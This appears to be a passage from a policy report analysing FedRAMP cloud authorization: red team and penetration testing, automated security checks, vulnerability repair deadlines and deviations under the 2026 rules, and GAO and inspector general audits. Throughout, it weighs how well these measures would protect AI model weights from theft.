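Penetration testers look for as many exploitable flaws as they can find within an agreed scope. A red team usually picks an objective, such as copying a particular file, and tries to reach it as a real adversary would. The staff responsible for detecting the attack typically get no warning, so the exercise tests their response as well as the software.

In May 2023, Rev5 added a red team exercise, control CA-8(2), for the Moderate and High baselines, in addition to the penetration test. The official text, copied in Cloudaware's *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises (M)(H)*, describes simulating "attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational systems" but lets the organization define the exercise. According to Schellman's *Recommendations for Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024), a provider may hire an assessment firm or use its own staff. If it uses its own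 staff, it supplies a plan and a report, which the assessor validates and attests to, according to FedRAMP's *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises*.

A provider's own red team knows the system well and may find things that an outside firm would miss. But it works for the company it is testing, and that company can choose an easy objective. The red-team report may still be the most useful document in a Rev5 package for judging how well the provider protects model weights. If the team's objective was to copy the weights out of the service, the report should show how far the team got and when somebody noticed. A report on a red team that only tried to deface a web page provides almost no evidence about the security of the weights.

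### Verification and validation

Under the 2026 rules, the assessor must both verify and validate each measure. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) defines verification as checking that the provider built what it documented, and validation as checking that the result does what it should. Suppose a provider documents that administrators can reach its model servers only with a hardware security key. An assessor might verify this by reading the code that configures the login system, and validate it by trying to get in without a key. If the login page enforced the key as documented but an old maintenance connection still accepted a password, the provider would pass verification but fail validation.

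FedRAMP tells assessors to review the measures themselves "at a technical level", including code where appropriate, and not to rely on documents or screenshots alone. If assessors follow this instruction, it removes a weakness of the older method. Existing certifications do not have to meet these rules until the first assessment that finishes after 1 January 2027, so most certifications in November 2026 are still based on the older method.

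Assessors also have more work than before. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), more than 150 rules apply to providers besides the security indicators, and assessors must check every applicable one. FedRAMP expects most of these checks to be "quick and simple". Even if they are, they leave an assessor on a fixed fee with less time to investigate the login system.

On the program path, the assessor no longer writes a separate plan and report or recommends for or against certification. The assessor's findings go into the provider's Security Decision Record, where the provider documents its security choices, and the assessor must check that the provider has not changed the findings' meaning. FedRAMP then decides whether to certify. On the agency path, the sponsoring agency can still demand a separate plan and report and a full recommendation. FedRAMP says it is "extremely rare" for it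 to do the assessor's work itself, though it did so for the Class B package of Google's Gemini for Government.

Assessors may now give advice during an assessment, as long as they don't promise that a particular design will pass. FedRAMP has also told them to stop enforcing "ghost rules", or unwritten requirements. This protects providers from arbitrary demands, but it also means an assessor can't fail a provider for a danger the written rules don't cover. The summary for customers should still mention risks that matter to them.

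### One indicator, traced to its evidence

The 20x route has 46 Key Security Indicators, down from 60 in the pilots. FedRAMP moved ten of the original 60 into the general rules and merged the others. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) directly concerns theft, because a thief has to get the weights out over some connection. The provider must keep reviewing its machines to ensure they are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". In October 2026 FedRAMP linked several more NIST controls to this indicator, including SC-7(10), which covers preventing the unauthorized removal of data (exfiltration).

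An invented provider could meet the indicator as follows. The frequencies come from the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*.

1. The provider sets a goal. Servers that run the model may send data only to a short list of addresses.
2. Its engineers write a program that reads the network rules of every server and compares them with the list. The program must run at least every seven days, or every three at the stricter level. Checks on anything other than machines, such as staff procedures, must take place every three months.
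3. The provider treats any mismatch as a vulnerability to be handled and reported. It does the same if the program itself fails to run.
4. The assessor examines whether the program works, whether anyone could tamper with it and whether it covers all the servers. Screenshots and saved settings don't count as evidence, except for judging the process that produced them.
5. The assessor writes a summary for this indicator, and FedRAMP reviews it with the rest of the package.

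This is better evidence than a screenshot of a firewall, but its value depends on who interprets the word "appropriately" and how. Suppose the list includes a large public storage service because the servers fetch software updates from it. The program then reports perfect results every three days, while a thief already inside can upload the weights to a private account at the same service. An assessor would notice this only by questioning the goal as well as the program.

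None of the 46 indicators lists CA-8, the penetration testing control, as a related control. Synack, which sells penetration tests, points out that no single control in 20x requires one every year. It adds that FedRAMP expects providers to include penetration tests in their regular summaries of vulnerability work. Penetration testing therefore remains part of 20x, but outsiders can be less sure what the tests included.

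### What the pilots showed

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the office finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 submissions in that time. It had granted 12 authorizations by then, so nearly every applicant whose review was finished seems to have passed. That could mean the applicants were good, the office was helping them, or the standard was low. The largest group of applicants sold software for managing compliance, so the pilot was hardly typical of the cloud industry. FedRAMP described the submissions as ranging from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing", and concluded that the assessment process would have to change entirely.

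The second pilot, at the Moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP granted the first authorizations on 6 March, from a group limited to three participants, and had approved six more providers by 27 April. It reported that its reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the checks, which suggests that some assessors had not read it. Assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover.

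The case for live evidence is strong. A screenshot shows one setting on one day, and the provider may have chosen which setting to capture. A program that reads the settings every three days will catch a change made a month after the assessor leaves. Its records also show how often things break and how quickly the engineers fix them, which a yearly inspection can't show well.

The main objection to 20x is that the provider sets the goal, writes the check and decides what counts as a failure. Rev5 providers also describe their own security measures, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a Rev5 assessor starts from NIST's wording of each control and six prescribed attack paths, none of which the provider wrote, while a 20x assessor starts mostly from the provider's own goals. Assessors can find a broken check by reading the code, but somebody also has to ask whether a working check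 measures the right thing, and the second pilot left assessors unsure how far to go.

Live checks look like the better evidence for the settings they cover. Rev5's attack tests seem better for learning how well a service resists an attacker. A package with both would be more convincing than either alone, and a 20x provider is free to commission a demanding penetration test and include the results.

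### Samples and complete checks

Assessors usually inspect only a sample when they work by hand. FedRAMP still considers sampling useful where a full review would add little or is impossible. A sample can give a fair picture of a system's general condition but can easily miss a rare fault.

Suppose a service has 100 servers, five of which have a wrong network rule, and the assessor inspects 10 at random. The chance that all five faulty servers are among the 90 left out is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96, or about 58%. If only one server is faulty, the assessor has a 90% chance of missing it. The assessor would have to inspect 45 servers to bring the chance of missing all five below 5%. With a single faulty server, even inspecting 95 would leave a 5% chance of missing it.

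If half of the servers were faulty, the chance of inspecting ten at random and finding no faults would be less than one in 1,000. An assessor can therefore learn a lot from ten servers about whether the provider generally follows its own rules, but the sample could miss a single faulty server, which may be all an intruder needs.

The calculation assumes the faults are scattered at random. Many cloud services build all their servers from the same code, so a mistake in the code appears on every server and a sample of one would find it. A sample is more likely to miss faults on the exceptions, such as an old server that somebody repaired by hand. An assessor who asks about these exceptions and inspects them first will do better than the 58% suggests.

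An automated check of all 100 servers removes the sampling problem if it reads the right setting and reports it correctly. It finds the five faulty servers, or the single one, every time it runs. It fails in other ways:

- The inventory may be incomplete. If an engineer starts three extra servers and never registers them, the program can report 100 passes out of 100 and miss those three at every run.
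- The program may test the wrong thing. If it only checks that each server has a firewall, it will pass all five servers with a bad firewall rule. A person who read the actual rules on ten random servers would have had a 42% chance of finding at least one.
- The fault may exist only between two runs. With a check every three days, somebody could open a connection on the first day, copy files for several hours and close it again.

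Inspecting a few servers by hand is therefore still worthwhile under 20x, as a test of the program. If the assessor finds a bad rule on a server that the program has passed, the provider has to fix the program and check the other 99 again.

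## Which known flaws may stay open after authorization

A provider can get its authorization before it repairs every flaw the assessor finds. Moderate and Low risks can stay open, as can a High risk that the assessor has re-rated. A Rev5 provider lists each of these weaknesses in its plan of action and milestones (POA&M), with an owner and a due date for repair. The agency's official reads the plan and can sign the authorization if the remaining risk seems acceptable. FedRAMP then checks that the provider has listed its weaknesses correctly throughout the package. FedRAMP's final report typically adds tasks to finish after the authorization.

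Allowing some known flaws to stay open is reasonable, because researchers publish new ones all the time and any large service has some open on any given day. If the government accepted only cloud services with no known flaws, it would have none to buy, or only those whose providers had stopped looking for flaws. But anyone relying on the authorization needs to know which flaws stay open, for how long, and who agreed to that.

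### The life of one entry

Suppose the legal software company from the earlier example runs its monthly scan on 3 March. The scanner finds a published flaw in the software library that opens uploaded documents. The flaw could let someone run commands on the server by uploading a specially prepared file.

1. The company opens an entry for the flaw. In its playbook for continuous monitoring, FedRAMP (2025) forbids providers to put several different flaws in one entry, so the company can't hide this one in a line called "outdated software".
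2. It rates the flaw. It has to start from the public score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. This flaw scores 8.8, which counts as High.
3. It sets a due date. High flaws have a window of 30 days, so the repair is due on 2 April.
4. Its engineers install a corrected library on a test copy of the service, check that documents still open, and replace the running servers on 24 March.
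5. They scan the new servers. The flaw no longer appears, and the company keeps the scan as proof.
6. The company marks the entry as closed in its next monthly report. At the next annual assessment, the assessor checks the entries that the company has closed since the last one.

For up to a year, agencies may therefore have to rely on the company's word that the flaw is gone. A server that was switched off during the second scan could still have the old library. FedRAMP does guard against companies hiding flaws by changing the scanner's settings, because it requires evidence that the settings have not changed since an assessor approved them.

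Providers have traditionally had 30 days to repair High flaws, 90 for Moderate and 180 for Low, according to two vendor and consultancy guides, Knox Systems' *Continuous Monitoring in FedRAMP* and Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ConMon Deliverables*. Each period starts when the provider detects the flaw. If somebody publishes a High flaw the day after a monthly scan, the provider may find it a month later and then take another 30 days to fix it, so attackers could have about two months. The Knox Systems guide describes a second deadline that shortens this gap by requiring providers to install security updates within 30 days of the software vendor's release, even if no scan has detected the flaw. This deadline doesn't help when the vendor has no update or when the flaw is an incorrect setting.

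### Deviations

The company could also have asked for a deviation, either to keep its entry open or to close it without a repair. FedRAMP's playbooks mention four grounds for a deviation, all of which have honest uses.

The company might claim that a finding is a false positive, meaning that the scanner reported a flaw that isn't there. Scanners often identify flaws by a program's version number, and a vendor may have patched an old version without changing the number. A claim that was true in March can become false in July if an engineer rebuilds the server from an unpatched copy. If the company has set its scanner to ignore the flaw, later scans won't report it.

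A lowered risk rating depends on other safeguards. The company might argue that a filter inspects every upload and that the server can't connect to anything important. If the agency accepts a Moderate rating, the company has 90 days to fix the flaw instead of 30. If the server is later connected to the main document store, the argument no longer holds, but the rating in the plan stays the same until someone changes it.

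An operational requirement is a flaw that the provider can't repair without breaking the service. For example, a court might accept only an old file format that only the flawed library can write. The agency's official may accept the risk. Nobody then has much reason to look for an alternative, so the flaw could stay open for years.

A flaw is labeled a vendor dependency when the provider is waiting for another company to release a fix. Often the provider has no choice but to wait. But the vendor may have abandoned the product, and the provider could have replaced it or turned off the feature. In that case, the label makes the provider's decision to keep using the product look like a delay caused by the vendor.

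The agency's official must approve deviation requests, and the assessor rechecks them and the vendor dependencies every year. These checks should catch claims that were never true. An assessor will find it harder to challenge a true claim that has kept the same weakness open for three years, so a reader with access to the plan should check each deviation's age as well as its reason.

### The Rev5 monitoring cycle

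Every month, a Rev5 provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases, then uploads an updated plan and inventory for its agency customers. It includes the raw scan files only if an agency has asked for them in an agreement. Each agency is supposed to review the material and decide whether the risk is still acceptable, but auditors have found agencies that did not read it.

A provider may scan a sample of identical machines if the assessor vouches for the sample and the agency approves. FedRAMP treats 1,000 servers built from the same template as one item, even when only some of them run the newest version. It recommends scanning every component that outsiders can reach without a private connection. Unexplained differences between supposedly identical machines are discussed with the agency's official, who may withdraw permission to sample.

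At the annual assessment, which covers only some of the controls, the assessor also checks the provider's claims that certain controls don't apply to its service.

Between assessments, the service keeps changing. FedRAMP divides significant changes into three kinds, and under Rev5 the agency has to approve two of them:

| Kind of change | FedRAMP's examples | Approval under Rev5 | Notice under the 2026 rules |
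|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Patches, firewall rule updates | None | None |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Agency | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Changing the infrastructure provider; training AI on federal customer data | Agency | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then 5 after finishing and 5 after validation |

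The notice periods come from Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the final rules. An engineer who changes a firewall rule to let a model server send data to one more address may be making a routine change, and no agency would hear of it. The exemption is understandable, because reporting every such change would overwhelm agencies with notices. But it means a customer can't use change notices to track the routes by which model weights could leave.

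### From a corrective action plan to revocation

Knox Systems gives an example of escalation. If at least 10% of a provider's submitted results come from scans that didn't log in to the machines, the provider faces a "detailed finding review". If this happens again within six months, it must follow a corrective action plan with dates for repairing its monitoring process. Elevate Consult warns that an agency can go as far as revoking its ATO if a provider misses repair windows. FedRAMP can separately revoke the certification.

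In July 2026, FedRAMP began this process against the ten services that had not answered its test message. According to FedRAMP (2026), it had sent each provider up to five emails, searched for other contacts and asked the agencies using the services for help. It then publicly named the ten services, including a security product from Forcepoint. Each provider had until 4 August to submit a corrective action plan and until 31 August to carry it out. If a provider submitted no plan, FedRAMP would revoke the service's certification on 5 August. Providers that had answered late could avoid being named publicly if they submitted a plan, although FedRAMP told all agencies about them.

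The threat of immediate consequences for not answering probably raised the response rate. In an earlier test, described in FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026), 80% of all services and 77% of Moderate services answered. In July, the first test with such consequences, 99% of services answered. FedRAMP had started these tests because providers with neglected inboxes had missed its messages about an emergency order.

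Answering an email is an easy requirement to meet, though, and a failure to answer is easy to prove. The case shows that FedRAMP will threaten revocation when a provider goes silent. It is weaker evidence that FedRAMP would revoke the certification of a popular service that answers every message but keeps repairing its flaws two months late.

### What changes under the 2026 rules

The 2026 rules replace the fixed windows with deadlines based on how dangerous each flaw is. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires the provider to assess whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit the flaw, whether data from the internet can reach it directly or indirectly, and how badly exploitation would affect the agencies that use the service. The provider rates that effect from N1 (minimal) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency).

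The repair times and most of the check frequencies in this table come from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026). Class A has the same repair times as Class B but has 14 days for evaluation.

| Step | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check samples of similar machines | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | Daily |
| Evaluate a detected flaw | 7 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| Reduce N5, exploitable and reachable | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
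| Reduce N5, exploitable but not reachable | 8 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| Reduce N4, exploitable and reachable | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| Reduce N3, exploitable and reachable | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| Reduce N2, exploitable and reachable | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |
| Reduce N4, unlikely to be exploitable | 64 days | 64 days | 32 days |
| Verify machines automatically, 20x | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | Not yet set |
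| Verify machines, Rev5 | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |

These deadlines are far shorter than 30 days for the worst flaws, but they can be longer than 30 days when a flaw scores High on the public scale and the provider considers it hard to exploit. FedRAMP defends this by arguing that attackers probably can't exploit most of the flaws that scanners find. That seems true of scanner output, and engineers who stop chasing harmless findings have more time for the dangerous ones. But the provider decides which flaws are hard to exploit, and a busy team has an obvious reason to conclude that a difficult repair can wait.

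FedRAMP says providers "should" meet the repair deadlines, so a late repair isn't automatically a violation. But the provider must report an overdue flaw and explain the delay. CISA's own due dates apply to flaws in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. The provider should repair these flaws fully even if another safeguard already blocks the attack.

For other flaws, a provider can meet the deadline by lowering the impact rating. For example, a provider with an exploitable, internet-reachable N5 flaw in a Class C service could reduce it to N4 within two days, to N3 in the next four, to N2 in the next 16 and to N1 in the next 48. If each reduction starts a new window, the flaw can remain in some form for 70 days after its evaluation without the provider missing a deadline. The greatest danger should be gone after two days, which is better than under the old system,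 but a report that the provider met all its deadlines doesn't mean the flaw is gone.

A provider must label a flaw an "accepted vulnerability" if it has not fully dealt with the flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or does not intend to. The provider must explain why, but no longer has to give a date for the next reduction. FedRAMP advises agencies, in most cases, to review only overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2, and to look at accepted ones mainly when they first appear on the list. It also encourages providers to handle related flaws as a group, which the old playbook restricted. Both changes save work but make a lasting flaw easier to overlook.

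The impact scale measures harm to agencies, so it can understate the danger of flaws that expose model weights. If a flaw let an intruder read the storage that holds the weights, and that storage contained no federal data, a provider could defensibly rate the flaw N1, for which the rules set no repair deadline. In practice, many such flaws would also expose the servers that answer federal employees' questions, and the provider would then have to rate them higher. A careful developer would quickly repair even a flaw rated N1 in its own interest, but FedRAMP's deadlines wouldn't require it to.

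The new incident rules have the same gap. Providers used to have to report any suspected or confirmed incident within one hour. Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment On Overhaul To Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) notes that this covered an actual or potential loss of confidentiality in the cloud service, which would seem to include theft of model weights. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the final rules as requiring a report only if an incident affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Providers might therefore not have to report a theft of the weights alone.

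For incidents that do count, the reporting deadline depends on the provider's class and the incident's severity. A Class D provider has 15 minutes to send an initial report on an incident rated N3 or above, while a Class A or B provider has one business day for an incident rated N1. Updates follow at intervals of between three hours and one business day, and the final report is due between three hours and three business days after recovery. Outages now go on a status page that customers can consult. The provider also sends a quarterly report that lists its accepted flaws and its incidents, or confirms that it had none.

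Automated checks change less for Rev5 services than for 20x ones, as the last two rows of the table show. Providers on both routes must now treat outdated documentation as a vulnerability, as 20x providers already do with failed checks. FedRAMP also counts penetration tests and bug bounties as ways to detect flaws. In October 2026, it linked the penetration testing and red team controls to this rule.

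On 10 November, FedRAMP announced that it would use its next test message to ask services about their progress on the new vulnerability rules. A provider that isn't ready when the rules become mandatory in December needs a corrective action plan to keep its certification through the grace period, and FedRAMP will notify all agencies. FedRAMP will revoke the certification when that period ends in March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports that critics worry providers will race to satisfy the automation and reporting rules without becoming much more secure. That could happen, especially where a provider builds a separate reporting system for FedRAMP instead of using the data its engineers already work with. FedRAMP strongly discourages such systems but doesn't forbid them.

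### How often a serious flaw is open

Suppose a service has 24 serious flaws a year, arriving at random and independently, and each stays open for 30 days. The average number open at any time is 24 × 30/365, or about 1.97. The chance that none is open on a given day is e^(−1.97), or about 14%. At least one is therefore open about 86% of the time, even though the provider never misses a deadline.

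If the provider repairs each flaw in 10 days, the average number of open flaws falls to 0.66, and the share of time with at least one open flaw falls to 48%. Cutting the repair time by two-thirds cuts that share by less than half. In this model, only the average repair time matters, so some flaws can take longer to repair than others.

These figures start at detection. If attackers learn of a flaw on the day it is published, the wait for the next scan also counts, and with monthly scans that wait averages about 15 days. A provider that repairs flaws in 10 days but scans monthly would then have a serious flaw open 81% of the time, compared with 53% if it scanned every three days. A customer who asks only about repair times could miss the longer delay before a scan.

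The model leaves out whether anybody can exploit the flaws, which probably matters most. If attackers could use only one flaw in ten, at least one usable flaw would be open 18% of the time if repairs took 30 days and 6% if they took 10. But a patient attacker can wait for one. At 2.4 usable flaws a year, the chance that at least one appears within a year is 91%, no matter how quickly the provider repairs them. Fast repair then protects the service only if the provider fixes the flaw before the attacker can exploit it. An attacker who needs five days to develop an exploit has 25 days to use a flaw that stays open for 30, five days if it stays open for 10, and none if the provider repairs it in three.

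Arrivals aren't really independent either, because vendors often publish several patches on the same day. This leaves more quiet days and makes the busy ones busier.

CISA's June 2026 directive shortens the repair window for agencies to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. In return, agencies may put off work on less risky flaws (CISA, 2026). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA acted because AI is increasing the number of flaws people find and attackers move quickly to exploit them. The three-day window is a policy choice based on CISA's judgment of how fast attackers are, not a measurement of their speed. The traditional window is 30 days.

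Under the new FedRAMP deadlines, a provider may take up to ten days to deal with an exploitable, reachable N5 flaw in a Class C service: three to check the machines, five to evaluate the flaw and two to reduce the danger. The same steps can take 18 days in Class B and three and a half in Class D. FedRAMP stresses that these are maximum times and that good providers will be much faster. Others may miss even these deadlines. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04 FAQ* cites a Verizon report that found organizations fully repaired a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the 38% they repaired the year before. The report wasn't specific to FedRAMP providers, and Tenable sells scanning software, but the drop is a reason to ask a provider for its actual repair times as well as its policy.

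### Warning signs in a monitoring record

Someone who can see a provider's reports for the past year should look for these patterns:

- The same entries are overdue month after month. FedRAMP suggests that agencies discuss overdue entries at their monthly meetings with the provider, so the minutes may show what excuse it gave.
- A closed flaw comes back. The engineers may have repaired the running servers but not the template from which they build new ones.
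- The provider lowers many ratings just before the repairs are due, or renews deviations each year with the same wording.
- The scans cover fewer machines than the inventory lists, or the scanner often fails to log in.
- Under the new rules, nearly everything is N1 or N2, or "not likely exploitable". FedRAMP itself warns that providers who reach such verdicts carelessly are more likely to suffer an attack.
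- A large service reports no findings for months. A broken scanner is a likelier explanation than perfect software.

A provider that searches harder will find more flaws, so a long list is not a warning sign in itself. Better signs are how long serious flaws stay open and whether the provider finds them itself or waits for the assessor. Providers may withhold details that would help an attacker, but they can usually share counts, dates and repair times.

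Even a clean record covers only the flaws that somebody has found. Scanners will miss a flaw that an attacker has discovered and kept secret, and they will miss most mistakes in the provider's own code. They also won't detect an employee who misuses legitimate access or an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Other controls, such as the review of access logs, are supposed to catch this misuse, and a plan of action and milestones will mention it only if somebody notices that those controls have failed.

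## What GAO and the inspectors general found

GAO and the inspectors general, who act as watchdogs inside individual departments, have checked several times whether agencies read what providers and assessors send them. Most of their reviews are about the agencies that use authorized services, with much less about providers, assessors or the FedRAMP office. It therefore helps to check whom a critical finding concerns before using it against a provider.

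### Whom the auditors examined

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) relies mainly on questionnaires, and its *Cybersecurity* (2026) on documents about eight systems. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2019) examines the FedRAMP office itself. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) covers five military systems that run on authorized services.

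| Review | Examined | Sample | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA Office of Inspector General, March 2019 | FedRAMP office | Its mission, four goals and eight objectives | Can the office tell whether it is succeeding? |
| GAO, December 2019 | Agencies | Ten systems at four agencies; surveys of 24 agencies and 47 providers | Do agencies use FedRAMP and follow its process? |
| DoD Office of Inspector General, February 2023 | Agencies (the military services) | Five systems on three authorized services | Did officials consider the services' known risks? |
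| GAO, May 2023 | Agencies | Selected systems at four departments | Do agencies follow six key security practices? |
| GAO, January 2024 | Agencies' and providers' experiences | Six agencies and 13 providers, two of which did not answer | What does an authorization cost, and what gets in the way? |
| GAO, June 2026 | Agencies | Eight systems at four agencies | Do agencies follow three key security practices? |

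The samples are small, and the auditors warn against generalizing from them. In 2026 GAO chose its four agencies partly at random, two with at least 56 authorized services and two with fewer, but it excluded the eight agencies it had recently reviewed. The counts are good evidence that a problem exists in several places, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is across the government.

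### Gaps in the agencies' own documents

In its 2019 review, GAO examined ten agency systems running on some of the most widely used authorized services. The packages it read described the agencies' own systems, including the controls that the provider leaves to the customer. A gap in one of these packages is therefore a failing of the agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and not of its cloud provider.

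The auditors picked 24 of the 97 core controls, which need retesting every year, and checked whether the agencies had documented the ones they were responsible for. Nine of the ten security plans did not fully describe the controls in place. Two plans from the National Institutes of Health omitted the authorization boundary. For five systems, the agency could not fully document that its authorizing official had approved the current plan, usually because someone had changed the plan after the official signed.

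The test reports had similar gaps. Only three of the ten summarized results for every selected control that the agency had to test. GSA left out the results for 17 controls in the report on one of its own systems.

One system had no open weaknesses, which left nine repair plans to examine. All nine gave an estimated completion date, but only one fully stated how much money the repairs needed and where it would come from. A completion date is less reliable when the plan doesn't identify funding, though some of these repairs may have needed only a few hours of staff time.

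Agencies were also supposed to tell the FedRAMP office which services they had approved. Agencies had written an approval letter for the cloud service in five of the ten cases, and the office had received three of those letters. According to GAO, missing letters could delay the office's warnings to agencies that a provider had suffered an incident or lost its authorization.

Many agencies also used services with no FedRAMP authorization, although OMB had required one since 2014. In the 2018 survey for this review, 15 of 24 agencies admitted using such services, and one reported using 90. GAO's January 2024 review found that nine agencies still used them. Some had reasons, such as a need that no authorized product met. So a federal agency's use of a service does not prove that the service passed FedRAMP's review.

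The May 2023 review covered the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury. None had fully carried out all six practices for the systems GAO examined. The practices with gaps included continuous monitoring, incident response procedures, and contract terms on security.

### Monitoring reports without a reader

The June 2026 review is the most recent and the most relevant to how agencies monitor a service after authorization. At each of four agencies, GAO examined one platform on which the agency builds its own applications and one finished application. The agencies were the State Department, the Department of Transportation, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA).

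The agencies had fully performed continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems and partly performed it for the other five. To be rated as fully performing it, an agency had to have a monitoring plan and carry it out, review the provider's reports, use vulnerability management tools, and collect and review audit logs.

The agencies did not show that they had reviewed the provider's reports for two systems, the platforms at State and the SBA. State's officials said they held no monthly meetings with that provider, where such a review would typically take place. They promised further information, but State never supplied it, explaining that the responsible teams had moved in a reorganization. The SBA also could not show that it had carried out its monitoring plan for the platform.

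That leaves six systems for which the agency showed it had reviewed the reports, more than the headline figure of three. Audit logs were a more common problem. SBA had no evidence that it collected or reviewed them for its platform, and VA had none for either of its systems, even though VA's own directive requires logs from all its cloud systems. Without the logs, an agency has little chance of noticing that somebody is using a stolen password. The provider may keep and read its own logs, but this review did not cover that.

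The agencies had complete incident procedures for three of the eight systems. The SBA had no procedure to ensure that its platform provider reported incidents promptly. Transportation was the only agency to meet every criterion for both of its systems, so the requirements are evidently achievable.

Military officials did worse in the 2023 audit. The DoD Office of Inspector General selected five systems used by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Each ran on a service that held both a FedRAMP authorization and a separate Defense Department authorization, which can add up to 47 controls. All the services were authorized at the right level. But none of the five authorizing officials could show that they had considered the services' known risks, as the department's rules require. Their explanations differed:

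- The Army official, who was responsible for an explosives safety system, did not know about the requirement. The official also believed that the earlier authorizations had already dealt with the service's risks.
- The Navy official relied on scans of the Navy's own system and on the two authorizations.
- One Air Force official claimed to have reviewed the risks before the first approval but had no evidence of it, and did not read the later monitoring documents.
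- The official for another Air Force system, Cloud One, relied on internal scans after approving it.
- The Marine Corps official never asked for the documents.

Internal scans are useful, but they cover only the part of the system that the agency runs, so they don't reveal flaws in the underlying layer that the agency inherits from the provider. According to the auditors, all five officials believed the two authorization processes had reduced the risks enough.

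This belief is understandable given FedRAMP's purpose. Under the Defense Department's guide, officials don't have to redo the assessments, but they should read the results and consider the remaining risks for their own system. An official who doesn't read the results knows only that another office found the risks acceptable for some general purpose.

### What the unread documents contained

The Defense Department's auditors then read the documents themselves, including the assessors' annual reports from 2019 to 2021 and the providers' repair plans from November 2021. The plans for all three services listed significant unrepaired flaws. Attackers could have used such flaws to bypass login checks, gain wider privileges or change the system's configuration.

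The DoD Office of Inspector General redacted the number of flaws as controlled information, so readers can't tell from the public description alone whether the backlog was ordinary or neglected.

The auditors learned about these flaws from the providers' own lists. They did not break into any systems or catch an assessor passing a control that should have failed. As far as this evidence shows, the providers disclosed the flaws as required, but the people who were supposed to act on the disclosures had not looked at them. This is strong evidence against relying on an agency's signature as a second check, but only weak evidence against the assessors.

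Others in the government may have read the lists, since the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) was responsible for reviewing them for the whole department and the Joint Authorization Board for FedRAMP. But nobody had judged whether the flaws were acceptable for each particular system. A flaw that is tolerable under a training website may be dangerous under a system that tracks munitions, and an official who doesn't know about the flaw can't add a safeguard against it.

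The inspector general recommended that DISA work with the board to make providers either repair certain flaws or document why the risk to the mission was low. DISA only partly agreed, replying that such flaws did not always endanger the service or the department's data, and that providers should analyze each one and repair it within FedRAMP's time limits. FedRAMP now makes much the same argument for its new repair deadlines. DISA's point is generally sound, but it isn't a reason for officials to approve a system without seeing the analysis.

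### Contracts that leave the agency little leverage

An agency that does read the reports may still be unable to make the provider do anything. For five of the eight systems in the 2026 review, GAO found agreements that set performance targets, said how to measure them and provided for enforcement. The agreement for one VA system had targets but no measurement method or enforcement provisions. The agencies could not produce such an agreement for VA's other system or for one at the SBA.

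Two of the five military contracts lacked the standard clauses that require the provider to hold a Defense Department authorization before the award and to report all cyber incidents. One dated from 2015, before the department's cloud security guide existed. Contracting officers added the clauses to both contracts during the audit, after the DoD Office of Inspector General pointed out the omission.

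In September 2024, GAO had looked at the same problem across 24 agencies and found that 17 had no language requiring a repair plan from a provider that broke its agreement. FedRAMP can still threaten to revoke a certification, which gives providers a reason to follow FedRAMP's rules even where the agency's contract is weak. But a customer with stricter needs has to put them in its own contract.

### What auditors learned about assessors

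In the survey behind the 2019 review, 22 of 23 agencies called the independent assessments beneficial to authorizing a service, including ten that called them very beneficial. Officials told GAO that they could spend less time on an authorization because they trusted the assessors. These answers are better evidence that the assessments are convenient than that they are accurate, because an agency that trusts the assessor and reviews less is also less likely to notice the assessor's mistakes.

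The agencies were more divided on whether FedRAMP had made their data safer. Eleven said it had, ten saw no change, and one said its data had become less secure because it had lost control of the data and insight into it. OMB objected that surveys like this measured perceptions, not whether the program met its objectives. GAO answered that it had set out to collect participants' views.

Officials also reported that the quality of authorization packages varied, so some agencies had to do extra work. They thought the Joint Authorization Board's reviews were slower but more detailed than those on the agency path. If the officials were right, two older certificates at the same level may have received rather different scrutiny.

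In the January 2024 review, three of the providers described problems with assessors. Two said that assessors interpreted FedRAMP's requirements inconsistently, and one of them added that a strict interpretation could greatly increase its costs. The third had trouble finding an assessor that suited what GAO called its "priorities and budget". One provider reported costs of about $367,000 for the assessor alone.

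Providers who pay such sums have reason to complain about assessors who ask for too much, but little reason to tell an auditor that their assessor was easy to satisfy. If assessors interpret the rules differently, some are presumably more lenient than others, and a provider could choose a lenient one. The complaints make it more plausible that this happens, but they come from a few companies, and none of them admitted to doing it.

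FedRAMP responded to the problem in August 2023 with new training, including on how assessors should document their evidence. It also planned to begin reviewing assessments in October 2023 to check whether assessment firms had used qualified staff. Both steps could improve assessments, but neither would directly show how often a qualified assessor passes a control that doesn't work.

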